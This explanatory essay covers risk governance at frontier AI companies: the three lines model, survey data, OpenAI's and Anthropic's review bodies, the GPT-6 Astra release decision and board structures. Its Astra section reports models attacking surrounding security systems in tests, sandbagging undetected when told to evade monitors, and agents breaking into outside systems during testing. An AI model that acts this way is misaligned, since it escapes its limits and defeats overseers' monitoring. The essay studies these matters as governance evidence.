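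A central risk team can catch an attack scenario that has no owner by comparing the list of scenarios with the list of owners. If it misses the gap too, the auditors may still find it. But both checks depend on the teams sharing what they know, which is uncommon even in older industries. The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, of whom only 9% reported a mature system for combining the work of the different lines.

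Nobody knows how often gaps in responsibility cause harm at AI companies. Schuett answers the objection that such gaps are rare or trivial by pointing to several moderate or severe cases in a public database of AI incidents. He thinks the gaps plausibly contributed to some of these cases, but concedes that there is no public data on this.

A different problem arises when the same safety team builds a safeguard and judges it. Suppose the engineers who wrote the filter also chose the 60 attacks used to test it. They would naturally pick the kinds of attack they had in mind while building the filter, which it is most likely to stop, so the result can be too optimistic even if everyone is honest. The engineers may also know that a poor result would delay the release and create more work for them.

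The IIA's text allows people to combine first-line and second-line duties, so a company can follow it and still let the person who built a safeguard decide whether it is good enough. The company has to add its own rule against this. Such a rule is hard to follow in a small field, because the people best able to break a filter are often those who know how to build one, and a risk team without them may miss the flaws. One solution is to rotate engineers, so that those who built the filter for one model test somebody else's filter for the next.

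### What experts thought in 2023

The evidence that AI experts support these roles comes mainly from one survey. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists to rate their agreement with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 people replied, about half from AI companies and most of the rest from universities and civil society. No company had published a safety framework at that point.

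The table shows the results for four governance practices. Some statements were optional, so fewer people answered them.

| Practice | People who answered | Agreed | Disagreed | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | 51 | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| Enterprise risk management framework | 51 | 56.9% | 5.9% | 25.5% |

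Respondents agreed with almost every statement in the survey, and average agreement was 85.2%. Support for internal audit was about average, and support for the other three was lower. By comparison, 98% wanted outside audits of models before release. Few respondents opposed the governance roles, but many did not know what to think of them. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many had never come across enterprise risk management.

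AI company employees were the most favourable group across the whole list but the least favourable towards internal audit. They gave it an average of 1.12 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.73 among academics and 1.36 in civil society. The groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

The respondents were specialists in AI safety and governance, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they could have included more people from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, reviewers rated the study highly but worried that it drew on people who already shared its priorities. One reviewer observed that the statements measure agreement in principle and leave out the trade-offs of real governance. A respondent could easily agree that a company should have a chief risk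 officer, but might have answered differently if asked whether that officer should be able to delay a release while a competitor goes ahead.

### How far companies have followed the advice

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that the leading AI developers had an internal audit team, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. Ben Robinson and James Ginns later argued for all three lines in *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*. According to a summary by the chatbot GPT-4o in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, they described the companies' practices as ad hoc and fragmented, with no overall structure. They recommended a central risk team under a chief risk officer, a written statement of risk appetite and regular outside audits, and wanted governments to require such arrangements.

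The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of an assessment by a non-profit organisation, found little progress by July 2025. All five companies it scored received 0% for having a central risk function. Four also received 0% for having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, while the fifth received 75%. Four of the five scored 50% or more for tracking risks. Companies were apparently monitoring risks without putting one team in charge of all of them, which fits Robinson and Ginns's description.

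The case for using the three lines model at AI companies comes from a small group of people. Schuett wrote the 2022 proposal and led the survey, the 2025 standards profile cites his proposal, and Ginns responded to the survey. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests. The EU's code of practice now calls for a similar division of duties, but this does not show that the division works.

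### The experience of banks

Banks have used the model for longer than anyone else, and their record is mixed. According to Protecht, Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted three lines of defence. Five years later the banking system was in crisis, partly because of failures in risk management. Regulators responded by paying closer attention to chief risk officers and board risk committees, and from 2012 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended the model.

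Schuett reports four weaknesses that the researchers Arndorfer and Minto identified in 2015 after studying the model's past failures. First-line staff had reason to put profit ahead of safety. Second-line staff were too close to the people they were supposed to challenge and came to share their appetite for risk. Second-line staff also often lacked the skill to challenge the first line. Finally, the quality of internal audit depended on the individual auditors.

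AI companies probably have a version of each weakness. A research lead may gain more from a successful launch than from a cancelled one, and risk staff who hold company shares also gain when a launch succeeds. The shortage of skill may be worse than in banking, since few people understand the newest models and most of those who do are building them.

Other critics argue that the structure itself causes harm by creating a false sense of security. Davies and Zhivitskaya, who studied the model in finance, summarised the complaint as "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A trader may take a bigger gamble because the risk team will check it, while the risk team may relax because the auditors will come later. Zhivitskaya adds that second-line staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. A risk team at an AI company could have this problem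 if it received a summary of test results but never the logs.

Defenders reply that these are faults of execution. Nothing in the model requires a bank to underpay its risk staff or hide information from them, and the model has improved in response to criticism. Davies and Zhivitskaya themselves consider it the most carefully worked-out system of its kind. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the model very hard to refute, because people can blame any failure on poor execution. A company that adopts the model should therefore say in advance what would count as failure, such as a risk team that has not changed a decision in two years.

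Arndorfer and Minto proposed adding a fourth line, made up of regulators and outside auditors who work closely with internal audit. Davies and Zhivitskaya thought that more lines would overcomplicate the model.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. One study of Denmark's 500 largest companies linked first-line and second-line practices to better financial performance, which is a different goal from reducing risk. There is more research on internal audit alone. At 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The study measured only perceptions, so the risk itself may not have changed.

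Better evidence will be difficult to get from banks. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions reported using the model, so there are hardly any banks without it for comparison. Organisations also implement the model differently, so two banks that use it may have very different arrangements.

Even if the model clearly worked in banking, it might not work in AI companies. The IIA notes that the law requires some regulated financial institutions to give second-line leaders a reporting line to the board, so that they have some independence from the people they challenge. The chief executive of such a bank can't remove that reporting line when the risk team becomes inconvenient, but the chief executive of an AI company that adopts the model voluntarily may be able to.

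## Internal review bodies and how they decide

In most frontier AI companies, a risk team's objection to a release goes first to a review body. This is a standing group or named officer below the board that examines the evidence about a model and then advises or decides.

OpenAI has published the most detailed rules for such a body. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns this role to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the chair and the members, who serve for one year and may be reappointed in the same way. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and the post is supposed to rotate.

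OpenAI's internal review group approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, and decides whether a borderline model falls under the framework. It only advises on releases. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk, and it can do so without the group, so the group cannot block a release by delaying. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI has committed to recording the reports the group receives, along with the group's decision and reasons. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive material.

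Anthropic relies on a single Responsible Scaling Officer instead of a group. This officer and the chief executive jointly judge the company's risk reports. Google DeepMind has several councils. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles.

Companies revise these arrangements often, so the table gives the date of the rules it describes.

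| Company | Who reviews | What they examine | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | A report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards | Advises; leadership decides and the board can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic (2026) | Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive | A risk report, with criticism from inside and outside the company | Decides; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on competitors' risks |
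| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | AGI Safety Council, Responsibility and Safety Council, Google's Trust and Compliance Council | The plan for responding once a model nears a capability threshold | Approves the plan |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Executive officers or their delegates | Capability tests before and after safeguards, with a recommendation from staff | Decides |
| Meta (February 2025) | A leadership team, after specialists have reviewed the evidence | An assessment of residual risk | Decides, or asks for more tests or safeguards |
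| xAI, now part of SpaceX (August 2025) | Risk owners for particular dangers | The risks assigned to them | Manages the risk; the rules describe no standing committee |

At Microsoft and Meta, the senior managers who review the evidence also make the decision. This is quick and makes clear who is responsible. But no separate body gives advice that managers would have to accept or reject, so a later investigator may find no record of a disagreement.

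### One decision, from first report to release

The best public record of a review body at work concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. It was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

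**The capabilities report.** Under the framework, staff first run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a new level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities. OpenAI notes that this report and the later safeguards report parallel two that Anthropic was already using.

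On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

Staff then gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this result may be inflated because some of the flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and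 exploited two previously unknown flaws.

Experts also had Astra attack real software without hints. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that that copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, an AI security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical definition concerns hardened systems, so OpenAI could have used this result to argue for the lower level, but it chose the higher one.

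The biological tests show that such a finding can depend on how staff score refusals. Four tests had thresholds for the "High" level, the one below Critical. Astra exceeded two of them on correct answers alone. Staff then counted refusals as correct, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. This raised Astra's score on a third test, of practical laboratory knowledge, from 63% to 90%, above the threshold of 80%. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution.

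Once a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the residual risk and any known weaknesses. For Astra, staff considered both criminals misusing the model and the model attacking systems without permission.

Some of the results were strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used prompts designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. Staff also gave the models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

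Some results pointed the other way. OpenAI's monitors check the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI also acknowledged that a harmful action could happen before a monitor intervened.

The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. It also considers whether other companies have already released models with similar abilities, and how well those companies protect those models. The group is supposed to keep any further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

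On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The model came out two days later, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. The process had taken 27 days from the first public warning. According to the system card, the internal Safeguards Report informed both the group's recommendation and leadership's decision. OpenAI published a summary of the safeguards but not the group's deliberations, so outsiders can't tell whether any member had doubts or whether leadership changed what the group proposed.

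### The missing standard and the rewritten framework

The decision on Astra depended on a standard that OpenAI's framework did not contain. The framework required the company to halt further development of any model with Critical cyber abilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

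*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes how OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It attributed these measures partly to Astra's abilities and partly to the July breach of Hugging Face, which involved another model, so they can't be credited entirely to the framework.

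But OpenAI continued the work on Astra that met the new security rules, and it restarted the large training run on 28 August. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether the security rules that OpenAI wrote in August count as the missing Critical standard. Even if they do, staff wrote the standard in the same weeks they were trying to meet it, when delay was already expensive. A standard set a year earlier would have been a better test of the company's restraint.

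The framework's wording leaves further room for judgement. The Safety Advisory Group has to be confident that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and two careful people could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether Astra's safeguards met that test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance.

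OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, it was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels it had imagined, mostly in 2023. OpenAI says it wants to connect the safeguards for training and deployment, and to take better account of future models and the environments they work in. It appears not to have published the new version by early December 2026, but *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, gives some idea of the likely direction. That paper sets out separate protections for research, internal use and release, starting with isolated test environments. OpenAI has not announced any change to the Safety Advisory Group's powers.

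OpenAI must keep the Preparedness Framework consistent with a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The Frontier Governance Framework relies on the Preparedness Framework, a voluntary document, for details of how the company governs deployment, including who decides. The two define severe harm differently. In the Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework is 50 deaths or $1 billion.

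OpenAI has different processes for changing the two documents. The Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the voluntary framework and makes a recommendation, and then leadership decides. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the legal framework. Material changes to it go before a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of the company's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. Leadership can rewrite the voluntary framework, which governed the Astra decision, more freely than the legal one.

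A review group also needs people to prepare its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, shortly before the Astra decision. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the report is right, the Safety Advisory Group could have kept all its formal powers while losing some of the specialists whose work it depends on.

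### Advice or veto

*How to design an AI ethics board*, a 2023 paper by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, describes the choices a company must make when designing such a board: what the board is responsible for, whether it sits inside or outside the company, who its members are, how it makes decisions and whether these are binding, and what resources it has. The paper presents a range of options because each has drawbacks and because several such boards had already failed.

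An advisory body leaves responsibility with the chief executive, who cannot blame a committee if a release goes wrong. Members may also speak more freely when raising a doubt does not automatically cancel a product. However, leadership can ignore their advice.

A veto removes this weakness but creates others. A body that fears a disaster more than a missed opportunity may block useful products, and a chief executive who can't overrule it has a strong reason to fill it with agreeable people. OpenAI's leadership chooses the group's members every year, so giving the group a veto would achieve little unless somebody else appointed them.

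A company could instead require leadership to explain in writing to the board why it rejected a recommendation. Leadership could still overrule the group, but doing so would be embarrassing. OpenAI's framework entitles the board's committee to ask for reports, but it does not expressly require leadership to tell the committee about a rejected recommendation. The committee might therefore have to already know about a disagreement before it could ask about it.

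A review body can't veto a decision that nobody brings to it. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using the model there, but later confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

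The joint board in this case had the authority to approve or veto releases, but a product team could start a test without its approval. A company can prevent this by building approval into its technical systems, so that engineers cannot give users access to a new model until the review body has signed off. People may also disagree in good faith about whether a small trial counts as a release, so the rules should settle this in advance.

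### Insiders or outsiders

Insiders understand the models and can see confidential results. They also have salaries, shares and colleagues that depend on the company's success. Outsiders have less to lose from delaying a product, but they know less about it and need the company's cooperation to learn more.

An outside advisory body can fail before it does any work, as Google's did in 2019. The company announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March, with eight members who were to meet four times that year. One member was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google closed the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

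The choice of members clearly mattered, and people often take this as a lesson about choosing uncontroversial ones, but the council's purpose was also vague. It was supposed to discuss difficult questions about AI across a huge company, with no particular decisions to make, so the public had little to judge it by except its members. A body with a narrow technical task, such as checking whether the evidence supports a claim about a model's hacking ability, gives people other grounds for judging it.

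Meta's Oversight Board rules on disputes about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a separate trust and has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts, but may reject its broader policy advice. Copying this for AI models would be harder. The Oversight Board can review a decision after Meta has made it and restore a post that was wrongly removed, whereas a review body for frontier models has to act before harm occurs, using evidence that may be dangerous to share.

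OpenAI takes evidence from outsiders but leaves the recommendation to insiders. The Safety Advisory Group may, but need not, ask for independent expert opinions. For Astra, OpenAI surveyed 14 external experts when it set provisional thresholds for some of its tests of advanced biological ability. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on site to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Outsiders with this kind of access can correct the evidence that reaches the review body, but they have no vote on what the company does with it.

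### One officer or a committee

A single officer can act quickly, and everyone knows whose approval is needed and whom to blame. But the arrangement relies heavily on one person's judgement, and that person may have competing duties. When Jared Kaplan became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, he was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. He had the technical knowledge for the job, but he was judging the products of research he helped to lead. Anthropic also requires the chief executive to agree, but this does not remove the conflict, because the chief executive also wants the company to succeed.

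A committee can combine knowledge of biology, computer security and law that no single officer is likely to have, and it is harder to pressure than one person. But members may defer to whoever knows most about the subject, and each can feel less responsible for the result. In OpenAI's group, the chair makes any final decision needed, so in practice the group may resemble a single officer with well-informed advisers more than a committee.

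A company could have a committee review the evidence and make one officer sign the conclusion. Committee members who disagree could add their reasons to the record. This takes little work, and it would give the board any objections along with the recommendation.

### Rules for urgent cases

Under OpenAI's fast-track rule, staff can ask the Safety Advisory Group to handle a report urgently if a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. The group's chair also works with leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI intends the rule for rare cases, such as a sudden change in what staff understand about a model's safety.

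The rule is sensible because it speeds up the response to a danger, not the launch of a product. But leadership can also decide without the group, and this power is not limited to responding to dangers. A chief executive worried about a competitor's launch could use it to release a model before the group has finished.

This loophole would be easy to narrow. A company could allow leaders to act alone when they are adding safeguards, pausing work or withdrawing a model, and require a full review before they loosen anything. A mistaken pause costs money but can usually be reversed, while the company can't undo an attack that a released model has made possible. If an emergency forced the company to release something early, for instance to help defenders fix a dangerous flaw, the group could review the decision within a few days and recommend withdrawing the model.

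### Training, internal use and release

Release decisions reach review bodies most reliably because a release has a date, a product team and a public announcement. Training and internal use are more gradual. A model may improve over several weeks of training while staff test it, then use it for a few tasks, then come to depend on it, with no single event that would prompt a review meeting.

OpenAI's voluntary framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers major changes to how people can use an existing model, and AI agents that are a substantial advance, even if only staff use them. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, staff must also select an unfinished version for assessment.

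The required safeguards depend on the danger. The table shows what OpenAI demands at the High level, beyond the tests themselves.

| Ability | Before or during internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security against theft | Safeguards against misuse |
| Cyberattack | Security against theft; safeguards against the model's own misconduct if internal use is on a large scale | Safeguards against misuse |
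| AI self-improvement | Security against theft | No specific additional safeguard |

At this level, a model that could speed up OpenAI's own research therefore needs protection against theft, but the table of requirements does not call for safeguards against the model itself. At the Critical level, all three abilities require safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the attention to misaligned models in internal use as a great improvement on the first version, but calls the proposed safeguards inadequate.

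The narrower legal framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might evade human oversight. A model used only inside the company can therefore receive much less legal scrutiny than a weaker one sold to the public.

In the July breach, OpenAI's AI agents broke into an outside company's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Staff run tests like this to find out what a model can do, and a review body uses the results to reach its decision. A body that waits for the finished capabilities report therefore can't prevent harm from the testing itself. Axios noted that Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during testing.

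OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. Astra models must pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted access before staff can use them widely. OpenAI also now monitors all of Astra's work with software tools inside the company. Before the breach, it monitored mainly the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and left some training and testing with tools unmonitored. These checks apply to every run, whereas a group of senior leaders reading reports could not review each one. At this stage, the group should approve the rules for the checks and hear about any cases where they fail.

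Review before internal use may come to matter more than review before release. A company that thinks a model too dangerous to sell may still want to use thousands of copies to write its code and run its experiments. Refusing to release the model protects the public from criminals who would have misused it, but doesn't protect anyone from what the model might do inside the company. It also removes the release decision, which currently receives the fullest review. Such a company would need its review body to approve each large expansion of internal use, based on the same kind of evidence it now demands before a release.

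## The board and other bodies above management

If a review body warns that a model is too dangerous to release and the chief executive decides to release it anyway, only the board of directors can stop the release or replace the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added another body to protect a public mission. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's.

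### What a board can do about risk

In the hospital example, the board should set the limit of one extra successful attack per century, because managers with a launch to deliver have a reason to loosen it. The board can also halt a release and dismiss a chief executive who ignores the order. The chief risk officer can brief directors in private, and internal auditors report to them directly, so a manager can't keep an unwelcome test result from them just by leaving it out of the summary.

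These powers are of little use to directors who don't know that anything is wrong. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Directors also need enough expertise to ask, for instance, why testers gave a model only an hour for each attack. They need time as well, because a committee that meets once a quarter could miss a decision made as quickly as the one on GPT-6 Astra. Even well-informed directors may keep quiet if they hold shares in the company or owe their seats to the chief executive.

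Many companies assign risk oversight to a board risk committee, a few directors who can follow risk more closely than the full board. OpenAI and Anthropic now have board committees on safety, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for a board committee. Anthropic's committee has two members, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. One of them, Vas Narasimhan, is also chief executive of the drug company Novartis, so he has experience in a heavily regulated industry but probably little time to spare.

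### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

In 2023 OpenAI's board had unusually strong formal powers. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the commercial business, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote.

On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many had expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

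The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but could not make the staff work for his successor or investors keep paying for computers. Companies whose main assets are their researchers and their access to capital are especially vulnerable to this problem. The staff's threat to leave was unusually credible because a rival employer was ready to take almost all of them at once.

The episode does not prove that a board cannot restrain an AI company on safety, though people often cite it as proof. An outside review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had prompted the dismissal. The board also gave staff very little explanation, so they had no specific danger to weigh against losing their leader and their money. They might have reacted differently if the board had delayed one model by three months and supported the decision with test results.

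Employees can also use their power to demand caution. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier in 2026. A board that wanted to delay a model would be in a much stronger position with those employees' support.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's new board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and included Altman as a member. In September, OpenAI made the committee independent, and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the committee gained the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

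OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, could have challenged the plan. Delaware's review lasted over a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 both states accepted a revised plan. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of it but appoints and removes every director.

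Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its purpose against shareholders' financial interests. But the memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain considers this the most important of the 20 concessions it counts in the two agreements. Not For Private Gain also points out that "safety and security issues" include every action and decision of the committee's members. The committee can therefore make the mission-only rule apply to a disputed release by taking it up.

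Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum also lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Management therefore can't overcome the committee's objection just by showing that it followed the Preparedness Framework. This matters because management can rewrite that framework.

Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He is allowed to attend all the company's board meetings, according to Fortune (2025), and receives all the information on safety and security that its directors do, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). This access doesn't help if management withholds something from the directors too.

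Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, about seven weeks before that deadline. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He is willing to criticise the company in public, but most of the foundation's directors still serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for directors in that position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

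The public record doesn't show the committee using its strongest power. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This shows OpenAI will sometimes hold back a finished model, but not that the committee made it do so. Managers may have acted on their own judgment or because they expected the committee to object.

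The committee's access to candid information is also in doubt. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Accounts of the dismissals differ. If the three are right about their colleagues' fear, the committee may now hear less from the people closest to the models, even though nobody has reduced its formal powers.

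### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. This form permits directors to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone who represents it. Anthropic thought the form alone was not enough, so it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a goal rather than to benefit particular people. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major board actions.

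Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public and listed them the following month. Its preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
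| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |

The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the general vote that elects the other three. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), one of the Trust's four seats needs additional approval, so the Trust can fill only three seats on its own.

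A vacancy can cost the Trust its majority even if no rule changes. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that directors chosen by the Trust became a majority in April 2026. By early October one of the Trust's seats was vacant, leaving three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force.

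The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors by majority vote. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, on which Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits. A listed company normally needs independent directors on its nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls its board.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four current trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the economist Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat is vacant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such a body may be adequate for choosing directors,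 but trustees who must approve a disputed risk report need some technical advice from people who did not write it.

#### Who decides on a release

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the Trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. Its direct power over releases is narrow, because Anthropic needs its approval only for risk reports that rely heavily on competitors' risks. To stop any other release, the Trust would have to persuade the directors it elected, or replace them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such decisions to go to the board.

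The prospectus describes risk oversight in fairly general terms. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that a team at Anthropic examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and that the company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this work. The Trust elected both of the committee's members, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, so its choice of directors also determines who oversees safety.

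Sharma suggests that boards ask what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year from 30 September 2026. If these are spread evenly over the year, about $17 billion would fall due in 90 days. The share sale brought in about $117 billion, so Anthropic could pay for such a delay. Customers, competitors and employees who own shares would probably put more pressure on the company to launch than the commitments would.

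#### Changing or enforcing the Trust's powers

A trust that investors can abolish has much less power than its voting rights suggest. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that under an earlier charter, the Trust's powers could be changed by 85% of the general vote, excluding the Trust's own shares, or by a more complicated set of majorities. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could still end the Trust.

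The share sale gave the founders a majority of the general vote, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing them to overrule the Trust if the employees agree. If he is right, this protects the Trust from impatient outside investors but leaves it exposed to the people it is meant to check. It would also give employees a formal say, whereas OpenAI's staff exerted their influence through threats in 2023. The employees might well defend the Trust, but its decisions could reduce the value of their shares.

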